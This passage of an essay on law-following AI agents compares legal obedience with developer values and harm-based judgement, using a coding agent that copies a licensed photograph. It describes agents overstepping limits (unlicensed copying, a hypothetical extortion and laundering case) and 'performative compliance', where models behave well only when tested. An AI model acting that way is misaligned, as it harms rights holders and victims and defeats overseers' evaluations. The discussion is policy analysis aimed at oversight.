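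They prefer the law to a developer's own values mainly because the law is more legitimate. In 2024, Google tried to make the pictures from its Gemini model more diverse, and the model depicted German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse. Many people concluded that a few employees were imposing their politics on everyone else. Elected legislatures make laws, the main sources of law are public, and courts can settle disputes about what laws mean. This is the same argument as the one about public bodies and speed limits, and it is probably stronger here because developers' values affect much more than a car's speed.

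O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask for perfect obedience. They would allow an agent to run some legal risk, and they consider it much more important that it refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They think the case for requiring obedience to the law is strongest for agents that work for governments, where legal immunities often make it hard to sue after something goes wrong.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Besides obeying particular laws, an agent could use lawyers' methods to interpret vague instructions, or owe its user duties like a trustee's. Kolt and colleagues treat obeying the law as necessary for good conduct but not sufficient, which resembles the lower-of-two-speeds policy. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) leaves open whether and why AI agents should obey the law, but calls it naive to assume that the legal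 order will adapt to superintelligence without help.

#### A coding agent and a photograph

One example from Kolt and colleagues is a coding agent that has to build a website for hosting content. Suppose the site needs a picture of a harbour, and the best one belongs to a photographer who charges $50 to license it.

An agent that puts the law first buys the $50 licence, asks permission or finds another picture. An agent that follows common practice copies the picture, because plenty of people do. An agent that tries to minimise measured harm estimates what the photographer would lose. If the user would never have paid for the licence, the photographer may lose nothing, so this agent copies the picture too.

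The objections to a speeding robotaxi also apply to the harm-based agent. It decides for itself whether its case is an exception, and its user saves $50 while the photographer bears the risk. If the agent builds 100,000 websites with ten pictures each and wrongly clears 2% of the pictures, it copies 20,000 pictures without permission. Obeying the law also takes little effort, since the agent can probably find a free picture of a harbour in seconds.

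Kolt and colleagues suggest giving such agents tools that check licences and the uses they allow. Researchers could then test whether the agents fill websites with copyrighted material and whether they ask permission first. The law could require companies to publish the results of regular tests.

#### Vaguer rules

Copyright law is often less definite than a numerical speed limit. In the United States, "fair use" permits some copying without a licence, and courts weigh several factors to decide whether it applies. A regulator can't add a 10% tolerance to that test, as it could to a speed limit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might predict how a court would decide, excluding improper ways to win, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Presumably the agent should also ignore the chance that the copyright holder never notices the copying. This method works less well for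 the many rules on government conduct that never reach a court.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal doesn't settle whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter is subject to Goodhart's law. If it is forbidden to copy the photograph, it might generate an almost identical one. To follow the spirit, it has to work out what copyright is for, which requires the kind of moral judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

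This is a serious objection, but law still differs from a company's values. Judges also interpret laws by their purpose, but earlier decisions and higher courts constrain how they do so. The basic speed rule is vague too, but a programmer can turn much of it into a stopping distance, and nobody has a comparable formula for fair use.

Strict obedience can also go wrong when lawmakers never expected it. Kolt and colleagues point out that most laws anticipate only partial enforcement, and that a car that never broke a traffic law could not speed in a medical emergency, even though the public may accept speeding in that case. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report similar concerns about privacy law, where fully automated monitoring could enforce rules far more aggressively than legislators intended. A reader of *Law Following AI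 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early forum post on the idea, raised the related problem that people write laws for the technology of their time. Legislatures can amend such laws, but perhaps not as fast as AI agents change.

#### Fewer data on outcomes

Measured safety is harder to use as a target for most agents than for cars. One proposal in the workshop proceedings comes close to such a target. Under it, an AI system would count as unreasonable if it caused injury at a higher rate than all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of activity, taken together.

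For driving, one could calculate this standard from the combined crash rate of people and automated cars. Suppose people have 4 injury crashes per million miles and automated cars average 1. If each group drives half the miles, the combined rate is 2.5, and a company whose cars have a rate of 2 would meet the standard. If automated cars drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate is 1.3, and the same company would fail. The standard therefore becomes stricter as automated cars become more common, without anyone rewriting it.

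No police force or insurer counts copied photographs in a similar way, and many victims of an agent's mistake would never learn that an agent was involved. Without those counts, a developer might rely on custom. In research described in the proceedings, human jurors deciding whether someone was negligent for omitting a precaution gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. Language models had the same bias. An agent that judged reasonableness this way would follow common practice, like a driver keeping pace with traffic.

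#### Less visible breaches

Police can use a radar gun to catch a car doing 48 mph in a 45 mph zone, but a passer-by may see no sign of an AI agent's offence. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' invented cases, criminals tell an agent to find people who have just made money from cryptocurrency. It identifies a teenager from an old email address, extorts $90,000 and launders the money before passing it on. This is both illegal and, by any sensible measure, harmful, but it is hard to find out that it happened and who was behind it.

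Testing agents before release may not solve the problem. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to obey the law during evaluations but breaks it when oversight is weaker. The paper cites experiments in which AI models adjusted their behaviour when they recognised a test. Kolt and colleagues add that agents trained to score well on legal benchmarks may still break the law in ways the benchmarks miss.

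Some participants at the workshop also feared that giving agents legal duties would divert attention from the companies that build them. Traffic law offers a precedent for keeping attention on the companies, since California sends notices of noncompliance to a driverless car's manufacturer. Hernandez Delgado wants developers to keep monitoring agents after release and to restrict the actions of any that misbehave. For the coding agent, an auditor could check each picture in a random sample of finished websites against its licence.
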